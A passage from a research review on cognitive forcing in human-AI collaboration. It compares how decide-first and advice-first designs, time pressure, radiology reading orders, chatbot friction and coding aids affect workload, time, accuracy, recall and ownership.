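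An adjusted model in the appendix seems to contradict even this. It estimates accuracy at 33% for the assumption questions and 52% for the control group, although the assumption group had the highest raw accuracy. But the model also estimates higher accuracy on the tasks with deliberate errors, where raw accuracy was lower. Both reversals would make sense if the model was predicting mistakes instead of correct answers. The paper describes the results as consistent with the raw data and does not explain the discrepancy, so the model is hard to use as evidence for either side.

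People rated the two exercises together as significantly more helpful than either one alone, though the combination did not significantly improve accuracy or reduce overreliance. People's own ratings are evidently a poor measure of whether a forcing design helped them, and may also be a poor measure of whether it made them work.

### A study that combined load with consistency

Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, had 108 people on Prolific choose which of two meals would better suit someone with type 2 diabetes. For each of 20 questions, participants answered alone, saw the AI's choice and could revise, then received further support and could revise again. The six groups of 18 differed only in the kind of further support they received: a text explanation, labels on the picture of the food, confidence levels for the AI and themselves, a request to estimate those levels, reflective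 questions, or a chart of past performance.

The researchers class the last four as cognitive forcing, which is a broad use of the term, since a confidence figure or a chart does not interrupt anyone. Buçinca and colleagues had counted a confidence figure as ordinary help. More importantly for workload, all six groups first went through a decide-first procedure. Comparing them can show whether one kind of support adds more work than another, but not how much work deciding first adds to ordinary AI help.

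The groups did not differ significantly on "consistency and cognitive load" (H = 6.48, p = 0.262), a score that combines how consistent the AI seemed with how much effort people needed to process its explanations. A tool could seem more consistent and also take more effort, so the combined score is a poor measure of effort alone. The researchers chose their sample size to detect very large effects, and with 18 people in each group they could easily have missed a moderate one.

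Chen and colleagues also calculated an "explanation information load" for each type of support. It was highest for the reflective questions, at 1.965, and lowest for the confidence levels and the performance chart, at 0.602. These scores describe the material on the screen and are not participants' ratings. The researchers suggest that entering confidence estimates and answering questions may have hurt performance by increasing cognitive effort, but the load scores don't directly support that explanation.

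Ratings of the system's complexity before and after the task might have helped, but the paper reports them inconsistently. Its table shows a significant fall, from 5.333 to 4.056, for people who saw the performance chart, but the text attributes the fall to the reflective questions. It is also unclear whether a higher score means greater complexity, because the text interprets it that way for one group but describes an average of about six as low complexity for another.

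The result is clearer for people who had to estimate their own confidence and the AI's. They rated the system's ease and usefulness at 4.111, compared with 5.204 among people who read a text explanation (p = 0.025). They also gave lower ratings for trust and comfort. Similarly, the high scorers in the meal experiment liked the forcing designs less but did not find the task significantly more difficult.

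### Why extra steps may not feel harder

The choice of baseline explains the largest difference in these results. In the meal experiment, participants rated the task as easier with cognitive forcing than without AI, but no easier or harder than with ordinary AI help. The first result is odd for the decide-first design, because its users did everything that people without AI did and then reviewed the advice as well. If they were rating only effort, they should have found the task at least as difficult. Perhaps they were also rating their uncertainty. The advice gave them a second opinion, whereas people without AI finished each question not knowing whether their answer was any good. Ratings at the end of the block may reflect relief at having that second opinion as much as the work itself.

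The measures may also have been too coarse. The published standard errors for difficulty in the meal experiment suggest that forcing could have raised or lowered ratings by up to about 0.3 points on the five-point scale, compared with ordinary help. An increase could therefore be as large as the difference in complexity that the study did detect, though not as large as the gap between working with and without AI. Ghosh and colleagues used more scales, but an average over five of them can stay level while mental demand rises and frustration falls.

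Their experiment was also better at detecting differences between tasks than between designs. Each participant did all five tasks and could compare the long ones with the short library notice, but saw only one version of the tool. In the meal experiment, people tried two versions chosen at random from nine, so many never compared forcing with ordinary help.

Ghosh and colleagues separately interviewed 12 people who tried the assumption questions, the what-if questions and the control version. Some did notice extra work when they could compare all three. One called the what-if questions "more mental work than I expected", and another felt that they interrupted their thinking. Seven people chose the control version as the least helpful, and only one preferred it overall. Three chose the assumption questions as the least helpful, usually because they already understood the AI's reasoning.

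The interviews also suggest that forcing can save some effort while adding effort elsewhere. Checking a long draft is difficult partly because it is unclear where to start. One participant had skimmed a draft without knowing how to check it, until the assumption questions led them back to a step that relied on information the AI did not have. Another felt the questions gave them a path to follow. For these people, answering a question may have replaced some of the effort of deciding what to look at. This could keep total workload about the same even though the user has more to do. An imposed wait is less likely to have this effect because it gives no guidance. Workload has risen in research on chatbot friction, but the result probably depends on the type of friction.

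Task difficulty can also hide the added workload, because people may stop trying. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two experiments on partial explanations, with 264 and 210 participants. Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with a suggestion alone, but full explanations reduced it more. The experiments mainly measured reliance and performance, so they provide little direct evidence about felt workload.

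According to de Jong's later summary, participants engaged with the partial explanations when they felt able to reason for themselves, and otherwise relied on the AI. On an easy question, the extra thinking may take too little effort to change a workload rating. On a hard question, where it would take more effort, people may skip it and accept the AI's suggestion. The average rating could therefore stay low in both cases, even though users would have done the thinking the design was meant to produce only on the easy questions.

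## How much longer do decisions take?

Working against a timer, people who had to solve a puzzle before seeing the AI's advice took about 14 seconds longer per question than people who saw the advice immediately. Without a timer, the gap was three seconds, which could easily be chance. Radiologists in a small study took about the same time whether they saw the AI's advice before or after making their own assessment. The extra time depends largely on how long people think about a question when the advice is already on the screen, and partly on how researchers time the task.

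### Timing a decision

Studies start and stop the clock at different points. In *Assessing workflow impact and clinical utility of AI-assisted brain aneurysm detection*, an observer started a stopwatch when the scan was open and stopped it when the reader closed the case, before writing the report. In *From routine full-spine radiographs to decision-oriented Risser stratification*, the clock ran from opening the image to confirming the final classification. If the timed period includes some paperwork, the difference between two designs stays about the same in seconds but shrinks as a percentage, so "20% slower" means little without the baseline time.

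Whether cognitive forcing appears to slow decisions can depend on when timing starts and stops. Stopping at the user's first answer leaves out the time spent reviewing the advice. If timing starts when the advice appears, it excludes any imposed wait, so a tool that withholds its advice for 30 seconds would look as fast as one that doesn't.

Researchers also have to decide what to do with very slow answers. Someone who spends 20 minutes on an X-ray may be stuck on a hard case or may have taken a break. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) assumed that radiologists who spent more than 15 minutes on an image had taken a break, and dropped those cases, about 3% of the total. Radiologists had told them that complex cases at work take 10 to 20 minutes, so the rule may have removed some real work, but the researchers report that the choice of threshold did not affect their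 findings. Swaroop and colleagues instead excluded all data from participants who took much longer on one question than on the rest, or who answered at least three questions in under three seconds each. This removed 4 people from their first experiment and 12 from their second. Researchers studying forcing need to set such rules carefully, because a design that makes people think should produce some slow answers.

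The measured time saving also depends on whether the median or the mean is used. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, a 2026 study, AI help cut the median reading time by 3 seconds (from 6.0 to 3.0) and the mean by 18.5 seconds (from 28.0 to 9.5). A minority of long readings pulled the mean up. For one reader working without AI, the middle half of the times ranged from 4 to 40 seconds. The median describes a typical case, but a clinic planning a day's work needs the mean because it accounts for the staff time spent on slow cases.

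In the spine study, every reader classified the images first without AI and then, at least a week later, with it. Because no reader started with the AI, some of any gain in speed could come from practice rather than from the tool.

Finally, people's pace depends on what ends the session. In the meal experiment, everyone answered the same number of questions for a flat fee, so participants who hurried finished sooner and earned more per hour. Hurrying is easy when the advice appears first, because copying it takes a few seconds. In the experiments by Swaroop and colleagues, the session lasted 20 minutes regardless of pace, so working faster only brought more questions, and the best performer in each condition received a $3 bonus. A fixed number of questions probably encourages more copying, so it may exaggerate how much time forcing adds for people who have a reason to get the answer right,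 though the estimate may be quite realistic for people who mainly want to finish.

### The alien puzzles

Swaroop and colleagues ran the most detailed study of time and accuracy together. Participants used each alien's own list of rules linking symptoms to medicines to find the medicine that treated the most symptoms. The best medicine scored 1, a weaker one that still worked scored 0.5, and a wrong one scored 0. The simulated AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a weaker one 20% and a wrong one 20%, for an average score of 0.70.

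Participants used an advice-first, decide-first, or no-AI version, or a mixed version that picked one of these three at random for each question. Under time pressure, they saw one timer for the session and another for the question. The question timer turned orange with ten seconds left and red at zero, then counted into negative numbers, and participants could keep working after it ran out.

In the first experiment, 159 people worked four five-minute shifts, with the timers on in every other shift. Without the timers, advice-first users averaged 48 seconds per question and decide-first users averaged 65. With the timers, the averages were 39 and 56 seconds. Deciding first took 17 seconds longer in both cases, and both differences were significant (p = 0.018 without the timers and p < 0.0001 with them). Scores for both designs stayed between 0.72 and 0.75.

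The averages without timers are misleading, though, because people who had worked against a timer kept working fast without one. Participants who began with an untimed shift were significantly faster in their next untimed shift, which followed a timed one. Those who began with a timed shift worked at much the same pace in the untimed shifts that followed. About half the participants started each way, so roughly three out of four untimed shifts came after a timed one.

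Practice may also have made people faster, but it probably doesn't explain most of the change. In the second experiment, people who never saw a timer had 20 minutes to practise and still averaged 76 seconds with advice-first help, compared with 48 seconds in the untimed shifts of the first experiment. Swaroop and colleagues suggest that people learn to do the task quickly and then keep the habit, even if it reduces their accuracy. If the same happens at work, staff who learn to use an AI tool during a rush may keep using it the same way on quiet days.

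The second experiment avoided the carry-over by assigning each of its 316 participants to a single session, either with or without timers. The no-AI groups were half the size of the others.

| | Score, no timers | Seconds, no timers | Overreliance, no timers | Score, timers | Seconds, timers | Overreliance, timers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 | 86 | – | 0.51 | 44 | – |
| Advice-first | 0.77 | 76 | 0.41 | 0.74 | 41 | 0.59 |
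| Decide-first | 0.79 | 79 | 0.36 | 0.76 | 55 | 0.44 |
| Mixed | 0.73 | 76 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 54 | 0.44 |

Without timers, the three versions with AI did not differ significantly in score, time or overreliance. With timers, advice-first users were significantly faster than decide-first users (p = 0.02) and followed significantly more of the faulty advice (p = 0.04), but scores still did not differ significantly. At these speeds, an advice-first user could answer about 29 questions in a 20-minute session, and a decide-first user about 22. Overreliance among advice-first users was also significantly higher with timers than without (0.59 versus 0.41, p = 0.008).

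Decide-first users followed much less faulty advice but barely scored higher. The possible gain was small because only 40% of the advice was faulty, and half of that still earned half a mark. If the 15-point drop in overreliance applied equally to both kinds, it could have raised the average score by at most 0.045, and only if people always found the best medicine instead.

The timers affected speed more than the order of advice did. They shortened the average answer time by 35 seconds when people saw the advice first and by 24 seconds when people decided first, and both groups' scores fell by only 0.03. People without AI also sped up, but their score dropped from 0.66 to 0.51.

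Swaroop and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes the order of advice matter more, but the evidence is weaker than it appears in the table. Based on the standard errors, deciding first without timers could have taken anywhere from about 12 seconds less to 18 seconds more than seeing the advice first. That range includes the 14-second gap found with timers, so the gaps with and without timers may not differ.

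The mixed group provides better evidence on the untimed case because its members used both designs in the same session. Without timers, they took longer when they decided first, averaging 60 seconds on advice-first questions and 95 on decide-first ones (p < 0.0001). With timers, the averages were 43 and 66 seconds (p = 0.017).

The untimed gap of 35 seconds probably overstates the time that a tool with a single design would add. Without time pressure, people in the mixed group relied on advice-first help more than people who had it on every question. Earlier research on advice that appears only some of the time found the same effect. Perhaps people in the mixed group treated a question that came with an answer as a chance to save effort. If designers use forcing only on selected cases, users may check the remaining cases less carefully than before.

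### Who gains from slowing down

Swaroop and colleagues split participants into two equal groups by how often they copied faulty advice. A participant's group in the first ten minutes predicted their group in the last ten, with or without timers. A tool could therefore identify people who habitually over-rely on its advice fairly early.

The researchers then compared the two designs within the mixed group under time pressure. On hard puzzles, habitual overreliers scored 55% with the advice-first design and 70% with the decide-first design, but deciding first took them longer. On easy puzzles, deciding first slowed them down without raising their scores. The other participants scored about the same with either design on hard puzzles and were faster with advice first. On easy puzzles, they took about the same time with either design and scored marginally higher when they decided first.

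The 15-point gain is the study's strongest evidence for cognitive forcing, but it comes from an exploratory analysis of one part of one condition. The mixed group under time pressure probably had fewer than 50 people, and only some were overreliers. A designer would also need to know in advance which questions are hard. Swaroop and colleagues deliberately made easy and hard puzzles look alike. In a hard puzzle, the best medicine used fewer of the listed symptoms than the alternatives, so users had to check many other medicines to be sure. The researchers suggest using the AI's uncertainty to estimate difficulty, which would work only if the AI were uncertain about the same questions people find hard.

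### Hurrying the review

Time pressure can affect the two stages of a decide-first design differently. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) separately varied the time people had before their first answer and for their final decision. The effect of a shorter first stage depended on the task. People generally kept their first answer, but they were more likely to follow the AI's suggestion when they had more time for the final decision.

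Time pressure can therefore make people rely on the AI too much or too little, depending on the design. When the advice comes first, a hurried user may copy it without checking. A user who decides first may rush the review and keep a wrong answer that the AI could have corrected. An organisation that requires an unaided decision but leaves no time to review the advice afterwards could end up paying for advice that hardly anyone uses.

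Professionals also rely more on AI under time pressure. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) compared the same 28 participants on a pathology task with and without time pressure. A score for the weight they gave the AI's advice rose from 0.48 without time pressure to 0.54 with it (p = 0.017). The increase is modest, and the score covers both good and bad advice.

*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of AI support in emergency medicine, takes the results from the alien puzzles as a sign that showing advice first may be the better trade-off when time is short. This makes sense if every mistake matters equally and other patients are waiting. But people under time pressure who saw the advice first followed 59% of the faulty advice, which could be unacceptable if the AI's mistakes are the dangerous ones.

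Longer tasks give some idea of how much time a first unaided attempt needs to be worthwhile. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) asked 393 people recruited online to act as city council members. Participants read seven documents about a company that had contaminated the local water, decided whether to accept its offer and wrote an essay justifying the decision. They had either 10 or 30 minutes, and could use a chatbot based on GPT-4o for the first third of that time, the last third, all of it or none of it. In a pilot study without a time limit, people took 20 minutes on average.

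Access in the last third is much like a decide-first design for a whole essay. Essays earned a point for each valid argument, each reference to a document and each judgement of how trustworthy a source was, and lost points for errors, repetition and invented claims. The average scores were:

| Chatbot access | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
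| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start did significantly better than those who got it at the end. About 38% of the people with late access, who had just over three minutes left when they got it, said they couldn't use it effectively. With 30 minutes, people with late access did better than those with early access, but no pair of groups differed significantly. The overall change in pattern between short and long sessions was significant (p < 0.001).

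People with early and late access had the same amount of time with the chatbot and the same amount without it, so the order probably explains the difference between them. Those who started with the chatbot gained little from the extra 20 minutes, while those who started alone gained almost four points. Late access led to about the same score as working without AI at all (5.77 and 5.76), but it made the essays significantly less one-sided.

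Everyone in this experiment had to stay until the time ran out, so it can't show how much longer people would choose to work with one order or the other. It does show that starting alone lowered scores considerably when people had half the time they would normally take, but not when they had one and a half times as much.

### Radiologists

Online participants are new to the task and have little reason to care about the outcome, whereas professionals have their own routines and may examine the evidence carefully whatever the screen shows them. Fogliato and colleagues varied when 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a company that runs pet healthcare services, saw an AI's advice. Each radiologist examined 40 X-rays of dogs and reported which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven saw the AI's results from the start. The other eight recorded provisional diagnoses, then clicked a button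 to reveal the results and could change their answers.

The researchers had expected deciding first to slow the radiologists down substantially, but the median time per image was 139 seconds with the decide-first design and 152 seconds with advice-first help, and the means were 191 and 189 seconds. The fastest radiologist averaged slightly more than a minute per image and the slowest over six minutes. The study had so few participants that it could have missed even a large difference between the designs. The published standard errors imply that deciding first could have made the average reading anywhere from about 80 seconds shorter to 85 seconds longer.

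The radiologists who decided first spent little time on the AI's results and rarely acted on them. They changed 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses, or about one for every four or five X-rays. Where their first diagnosis disagreed with the AI, they changed it 5% of the time. This helps explain why the extra stage added so little time. Fogliato and colleagues also suggest that the radiologists who saw the AI's results first may have considered them more carefully, which would have lengthened their readings. Those radiologists were more likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI.

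The order did affect the diagnoses. When the AI flagged a finding, advice-first users reported it 71% of the time and decide-first users 65% of the time. Overall accuracy was almost the same, at 91% and 90%. The AI alone was more accurate than either group, at 94%, so ignoring it to save time could lead to more errors.

The radiologists' impressions of speed did not match the measured times. On a seven-point scale, advice-first users rated the AI 4.2 for making them faster, while decide-first users rated it 2.5 (p = 0.05). Someone who has already finished a diagnosis is likely to see the advice as extra work, even if the whole case took no longer. A tool that feels slow may be hard to introduce.

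Deciding first worked better in *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, another experiment with physicians. They diagnosed cases while thinking aloud, either without AI, with AI advice from the start, or with AI advice after their own diagnosis. They did best when the advice came afterwards and worst without AI. The researchers found that physicians who decided first processed the clinical information more thoroughly and engaged more with the AI's reasoning, which made them better at telling good advice from bad. The veterinary radiologists mostly looked briefly at the advice and moved on. Having to think aloud may have kept the physicians from doing the same.

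### Second readers and concurrent readers

Radiology researchers have compared these two orders for much longer, under different names. When AI is a "second reader", the radiologist reads the scan alone before seeing the AI's marks, as in a decide-first design. When it is a "concurrent reader", the marks are visible from the start.

Singh, Gunda and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, reviewed seven studies, published between 2010 and 2022, of radiologists looking for lung nodules on CT scans. The earlier studies used software that predates modern deep learning, so they are mainly of historical interest. In the studies used to estimate reading time, radiologists took between 135 and 235 seconds per scan without AI. Adding AI as a second reader lengthened the reading by an average of 78 seconds in three studies, while using it as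 a concurrent reader shortened the reading by 11 seconds in two.

Neither change was significant, and both estimates are very uncertain. The interval for second reading runs from 58 seconds faster to 213 seconds slower, and the interval for concurrent reading extends about eight minutes in each direction. The lack of significance is poor evidence that second reading adds no time, because the radiologist checks the marks in addition to doing a complete reading.

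AI helped radiologists find more nodules in both arrangements. Across the studies, it raised the share they found from 21–74% to 38–86% as a second reader, and from 64–72% to 80–84% as a concurrent reader. These ranges don't show which arrangement is better, since they come from different scans, readers and generations of software. Four of the five studies that counted false alarms found more of them with AI, by 0.05 to 1.86 per scan, and every false mark takes time to dismiss.

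A few studies compared concurrent and second reading directly. *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on the Radiologists' Assessment*, a 2023 review that included two such comparisons, reported that radiologists found about two percentage points more nodules when AI was the second reader. It also found that reporting took less time with concurrent reading and more with second reading, and considered concurrent reading much more practical for busy radiologists. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a guide from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, similarly describes concurrent reading as faster, with minimally poorer performance, but notes that the evidence is limited and the results vary. In this older work, second reading probably improved detection slightly but took noticeably more time.

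More recent studies mostly compare AI help with no AI, which at least shows how much time a decide-first design might give up. In the 2026 breast ultrasound study, AI help halved the median reading time, but two of the six readers were no faster. *World of ScoreCraft* (2025) timed technologists as they classified short segments of overnight sleep recordings. On standard recordings, the AI's recommendations saved about 0.3 seconds per segment, or 13%. This would save about 17 minutes on a recording that normally takes two hours to score. On recordings from sensors that patients had put on themselves, the recommendations saved only 4%.

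The technologists spent 0.3 seconds longer on segments of standard recordings when the AI's recommendation was wrong, so some of them apparently noticed a problem without a forcing design. But if they had to classify every segment before seeing the AI's answer, they would be unlikely to keep the 17-minute time saving.

### Where the extra seconds come from

Having users decide before they see the AI's advice can add time in two ways. They lose any shortcut the advice would have offered, and they have to review the advice after answering. The time the shortcut would have saved is roughly the unaided time minus the advice-first time, and the review time is roughly the decide-first time minus the unaided time. Together these make up the full difference between decide-first and advice-first times.

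| Alien puzzles, second experiment | Unaided | Advice-first | Decide-first | Shortcut given up | Review added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timers, one design throughout | 44 s | 41 s | 55 s | 3 s | 11 s |
| No timers, one design throughout | 86 s | 76 s | 79 s | 10 s | −7 s |
| No timers, mixed designs | 86 s | 60 s | 95 s | 26 s | 9 s |

The individual figures are imprecise, particularly without timers, where the unaided average has a standard error of 12 seconds. The unaided time in the last row also comes from people who never had AI help. A review can't take negative time, so the −7 seconds must come from chance or from people hurrying their first answer because they knew advice was coming.

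When the design stayed the same throughout, people who saw the advice immediately spent almost as long on a puzzle as people without AI. They were evidently doing much of the reasoning anyway, so having to decide first mostly made them do it before they saw the advice. Swaroop and colleagues point out that unfamiliar logic puzzles may make everyone think analytically, with or without forcing. Under time pressure, the added time seems to have come mainly from the review. In the untimed mixed group, having to decide first kept people from skipping much of the work, as they did when the advice occasionally came early.

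Making people decide before they see the AI's advice is therefore likely to add the most time to quick, repetitive judgements in which good advice lets them skip most of the work, such as scoring sleep recordings. It should add less when people have to examine the evidence closely anyway, as with a lung scan, where most of the extra time probably comes from the second look and the false alarms. The unaided attempt is nearly all extra time for someone who would otherwise have copied the AI's answer, but that person also has the most to gain from it.

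A decide-first design that adds no time may not improve decisions. Its users may have been thinking carefully all along, or they may be skipping the review, as the veterinary radiologists seem to have done. Researchers can't tell which from completion time alone, so they also need to count how often people change a wrong first answer after seeing good advice.

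## What does it cost when people write or code with a chatbot?

A chatbot saves people work when they write or code, so a design that makes it harder to use can cancel that saving. In one experiment with six such designs, people took longer on average to write a short text with each design than without AI, and they rated five of the six as more work. The designs are relatively less burdensome in programming, where AI saves novices far more time.

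Chatbot researchers usually call these designs "friction", meaning any deliberate constraint that slows or limits use of the AI. The term is broader than cognitive forcing, since some of these constraints mainly add manual work.

### Six altered chatbots

Chen and Gero had 24 people each write eight texts of 50 to 80 words on topics such as nuclear power and universal basic income. They wrote one text with an ordinary chatbot, one without AI and one with each of six altered chatbots:

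- Think Multiplier accepted only prompts of at least 20 words, and limited its reply to about half the length of the prompt.
- User Echo had the user draft an answer after sending a prompt, then gave feedback on the draft and added to it.
- Hold Reveal blurred the reply except while the user held down the 1, 2, 9 and 0 keys together.
- Timer Lockout showed the reply for 15 seconds each time the user moved a slider, and blocked copying.
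- Less is More replied with one sentence at a time.
- Elenchus, named after Socrates' method of cross-examination, replied only with questions.

All the chatbots ran on GPT-4o, and people used them in different orders. User Echo is the closest to a decide-first design. Chen and Gero also tried making people wait a long time for each reply, but dropped the idea because the wait seemed out of proportion to such short exchanges and might feel like a punishment.

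After each text, participants rated five of the six NASA-TLX scales, leaving out temporal demand. The table shows the average time per text and how much higher each rating was than with the ordinary chatbot. Overall workload is the unweighted average of the five scales. The ratings appear to use the questionnaire's 20 steps, so multiplying a rating difference by five roughly converts it to a 0-to-100 scale.

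| Version | Minutes | Overall workload | Mental demand | Effort | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 3.2 | – | – | – | – |
| No AI | 4.5 | +3.4 | +6.7 | +6.1 | +1.7 |
| User Echo | 5.2–5.4 | +2.1 | +3.4 | +4.0 | +2.3 |
| Hold Reveal | 5.2–5.4 | +4.6 | +4.3 | +5.9 | +5.7 |
| Less is More | 5.2–5.4 | +4.6 | +5.5 | +6.9 | +5.8 |
| Elenchus | 6.1 | +5.6 | +8.0 | +9.2 | +6.5 |
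| Timer Lockout | 5.2–5.4 | +5.7 | +6.6 | +7.5 | +7.5 |
| Think Multiplier | 6.6 | +5.7 | +7.3 | +8.8 | +7.6 |

All six altered chatbots significantly increased time and overall workload compared with the ordinary one. People averaged 3.15 minutes with the ordinary chatbot. Think Multiplier more than doubled that, adding 3.41 minutes. Elenchus added 2.96 minutes, and the other four added between 2.00 and 2.26.

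Writing without AI added 1.33 minutes, so people using the altered chatbots took between 40 seconds and two minutes longer than people writing without AI. Chen and Gero report significance tests only against the ordinary chatbot, but the intervals around the averages are a rough guide to how reliable these differences are. Think Multiplier added between 2.32 and 4.90 minutes and writing without AI added between 0.76 and 2.06, so Think Multiplier was very probably slower. The intervals for the four middle versions overlap considerably with the one for writing without AI, so their smaller differences could be due to chance.

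The texts were short, which put any chatbot at a disadvantage. A person can write 80 words in under five minutes, so a chatbot can save little time, and each exchange takes time to write a prompt and read the reply. People sent an average of six prompts per text with Less is More and about two with the ordinary chatbot. Even a restricted chatbot might save time on a long report. People also used each altered chatbot for only one text, so the times include learning its rules, whereas all but one participant had already used generative AI for writing. Practice would probably make people faster, although the restrictions might also irritate them more over time.

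### Effort on the text and effort on the interface

Writing without AI was much more mentally demanding than using the ordinary chatbot, but only slightly more frustrating. Five of the six altered chatbots added a lot of frustration. Frustration accounted for about half of the extra workload of using Think Multiplier compared with writing without AI.

Timer Lockout is the clearest example of a design that adds workload without adding mental demand. Participants found it about as mentally demanding as writing without AI, and more than four-fifths of its extra workload over that baseline came from frustration and physical demand. Hold Reveal was less mentally demanding than writing without AI, but frustration and physical demand made its overall workload higher.

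Participants also described this difference in interviews. One said that with Timer Lockout and Hold Reveal they were preoccupied with "how to deal with this sudden loss of info" instead of developing their ideas. Another said that Hold Reveal kept both hands busy, so they couldn't scroll properly. Elenchus more often required effort on the writing, and one participant found its questions useful for deciding what to think about. But another already knew what they wanted to argue and needed supporting information, so the questions got in their way.

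One participant said Think Multiplier made them think and write a lot, so most of the points in the text were their own. Another objected to having to "supply 100 words to get back 50 words", and some people padded their prompts to meet the minimum length.

People rated User Echo as less work than writing without AI, although it took longer. Participants in the meal experiment similarly found the task easier with cognitive forcing than without AI. With User Echo, the chatbot still supplied fairly complete prose after the user's draft, so people kept much of the help with wording. The other versions mostly restricted that help or made it awkward to use. Keeping that help may also explain why Ghosh and colleagues found no significant rise in workload when they added questions about an AI's plan, since their participants still received the finished draft.

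The ordinary chatbot may also be harder to use than people's ratings suggest. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), developers read code with and without AI while also responding to small vibrations. Their reactions were about 11% slower with AI, a sign of higher workload, but their NASA-TLX ratings afterwards did not show it. If the same happens in writing, ratings could exaggerate how much friction adds to the workload of ordinary AI help. Testing this would require repeating the vibration task with an altered chatbot.

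### Memory and ownership

Chen and Gero measured how well people remembered their texts and how strongly they felt the writing was their own, rather than how good the texts were. After the interview, participants did 50 simple sums to clear their short-term memory, then wrote down as much of each text as they could remember. The researchers gave each sentence no credit, half credit or full credit.

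| Version | Recall (0–1) | Ownership (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 0.38 | 2.00 |
| User Echo | 0.45 | 3.04 |
| Less is More | 0.59 | 3.38 |
| Hold Reveal | 0.61 | 3.00 |
| Think Multiplier | 0.61 | 3.92 |
| Timer Lockout | 0.67 | 3.21 |
| Elenchus | 0.78 | 4.25 |
| No AI | 0.88 | 4.71 |

Every altered chatbot significantly increased people's sense of ownership compared with the ordinary one, and all except User Echo significantly improved recall. Elenchus came closest to writing without AI on both measures. But people remembered more and felt more ownership when they wrote without AI than with any chatbot, and they finished sooner than with any of the altered ones.

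Having to write or retype the words may explain much of the improvement in recall, so better recall doesn't necessarily mean that people thought more deeply about the topic. Users of the ordinary chatbot could paste in sentences they had barely read, while Timer Lockout blocked copying and Hold Reveal made it impractical. People remembered their texts slightly better with Timer Lockout than with Think Multiplier, even though much of Timer Lockout's extra workload came from handling the interface.

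In a second memory test, participants saw four sentences, one of them a paraphrase, and had to pick the one they had written. They chose correctly 63% of the time for texts written with the ordinary chatbot. Only Less is More and Elenchus significantly improved on this, both to above 95%. These were also the versions that never supplied a complete, ready-to-use passage. Both tests took place in the same session as the writing, so they provide little evidence of what people would remember a week later.

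The ownership ratings partly conflict with the interviews. User Echo had one of the lowest ownership ratings among the altered chatbots, but it was the second most common answer when the interviewer asked which friction gave people the greatest sense of ownership. Several people liked being asked for their own idea before the chatbot wrote anything. They may have felt the idea was theirs even when the wording was not.

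Joshi and Vogel (2025), in *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership*, made short prompts more laborious to send. In their first experiment, 29 people used a chatbot to generate short stories. Anyone whose prompt was under 150 words had to hold down the submit button for up to 60 seconds in one version, or move a slider up and down as many as 225 times in another. Longer prompts needed less holding or sliding. The median results were:

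| | Ordinary | Hold button | Move slider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt length (words) | 15 | 35 | 49 |
| Mental demand (0–100) | 4 | 15 | 16 |
| Effort (0–100) | 4 | 20 | 20 |
| Frustration (0–100) | 1 | 10 | 6 |
| Ownership (0–100) | 28 | 41 | 48 |

Both versions significantly increased every measure in the table. The workload ratings stayed low, however, because the chatbot still wrote the whole story. In each version, 16 of the 29 people sent a prompt no longer than the one they had written when they first tried the button or slider, although some of their prompts were already long enough to avoid the slider.

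In a second experiment, 30 other people also saw suggestions for what to add to their prompts. Median prompt length rose to over 150 words in both altered versions, but people did not feel significantly more ownership than those in the first experiment. Median effort was 50 with the button, 45 with the slider and 9.5 with the ordinary version. Everyone in both experiments used the ordinary version first, so some of the differences could come from practice or from growing more interested in the task.

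An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help* (2024), reports that even people who wrote very long prompts felt less ownership than people who wrote alone. Friction therefore seems to restore only part of the ownership people lose when they use AI.

It is less clear how much ordinary AI help reduces workload. In *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), AI assistance lowered the raw TLX workload score by about 0.9 points on a seven-point scale, while writers' sense of ownership fell by about one point. But *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) reports no reliable difference in workload or completion time between writing with and without AI suggestions. When suggestions save so little time, almost any added step is likely to make using the tool slower than working alone.

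### Learning to code

A programming student may have a better reason to accept a slower tool, because the extra work might help them write code later without AI. Kazemitabaar and colleagues tested this in two studies with university students taking a data structures course.

In the first study, 82 students completed four programming tasks with AI and then two similar ones without it. Some used an ordinary version that immediately showed the code and an explanation. Others used one of seven techniques that made them do an exercise to get the code, such as typing over every line, putting scrambled lines in order, fixing errors the researchers' software had inserted, or predicting the values of variables. Each group had only 10 or 11 students.

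The ordinary version was the fastest, averaging 596 seconds. Lead-and-Reveal, in which students worked out each step before seeing the corresponding line, took 914 seconds. Typing over the code took 1,033 seconds and ordering scrambled lines took 1,055. Students who used Lead-and-Reveal averaged 58.3 on the later tasks, compared with 31.5 for those who used the ordinary version. This large difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.058), and neither were the gains from the other techniques. The researchers calculated that a reliable test would have needed 153 students.

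Frustration was highest among students who had to fix inserted errors, at 72.7 compared with 46.7 for the ordinary version. This difference (p = 0.035) did not meet the researchers' threshold of p = 0.007, which was strict because they were comparing seven techniques. Students also ran the finished code less often with some techniques, averaging 0.6 runs after predicting the variables compared with 3.9 with the ordinary version. Predicting the variables had already taken them through the code step by step, so it probably replaced some checking they would have done anyway.

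For the second study, the researchers improved Lead-and-Reveal and Trace-and-Predict, the technique based on predicting variables. Both now required students to explain the code in their own words. All 42 students used both techniques and the ordinary version, then completed tasks without AI.

| | Ordinary | Lead-and-Reveal | Trace-and-Predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion time (seconds) | 471 | 857 | 1,251 |
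| Raw TLX | 58.9 | 59.6 | 67.1 |
| Temporal demand | 55.2 | 62.9 | 75.2 |
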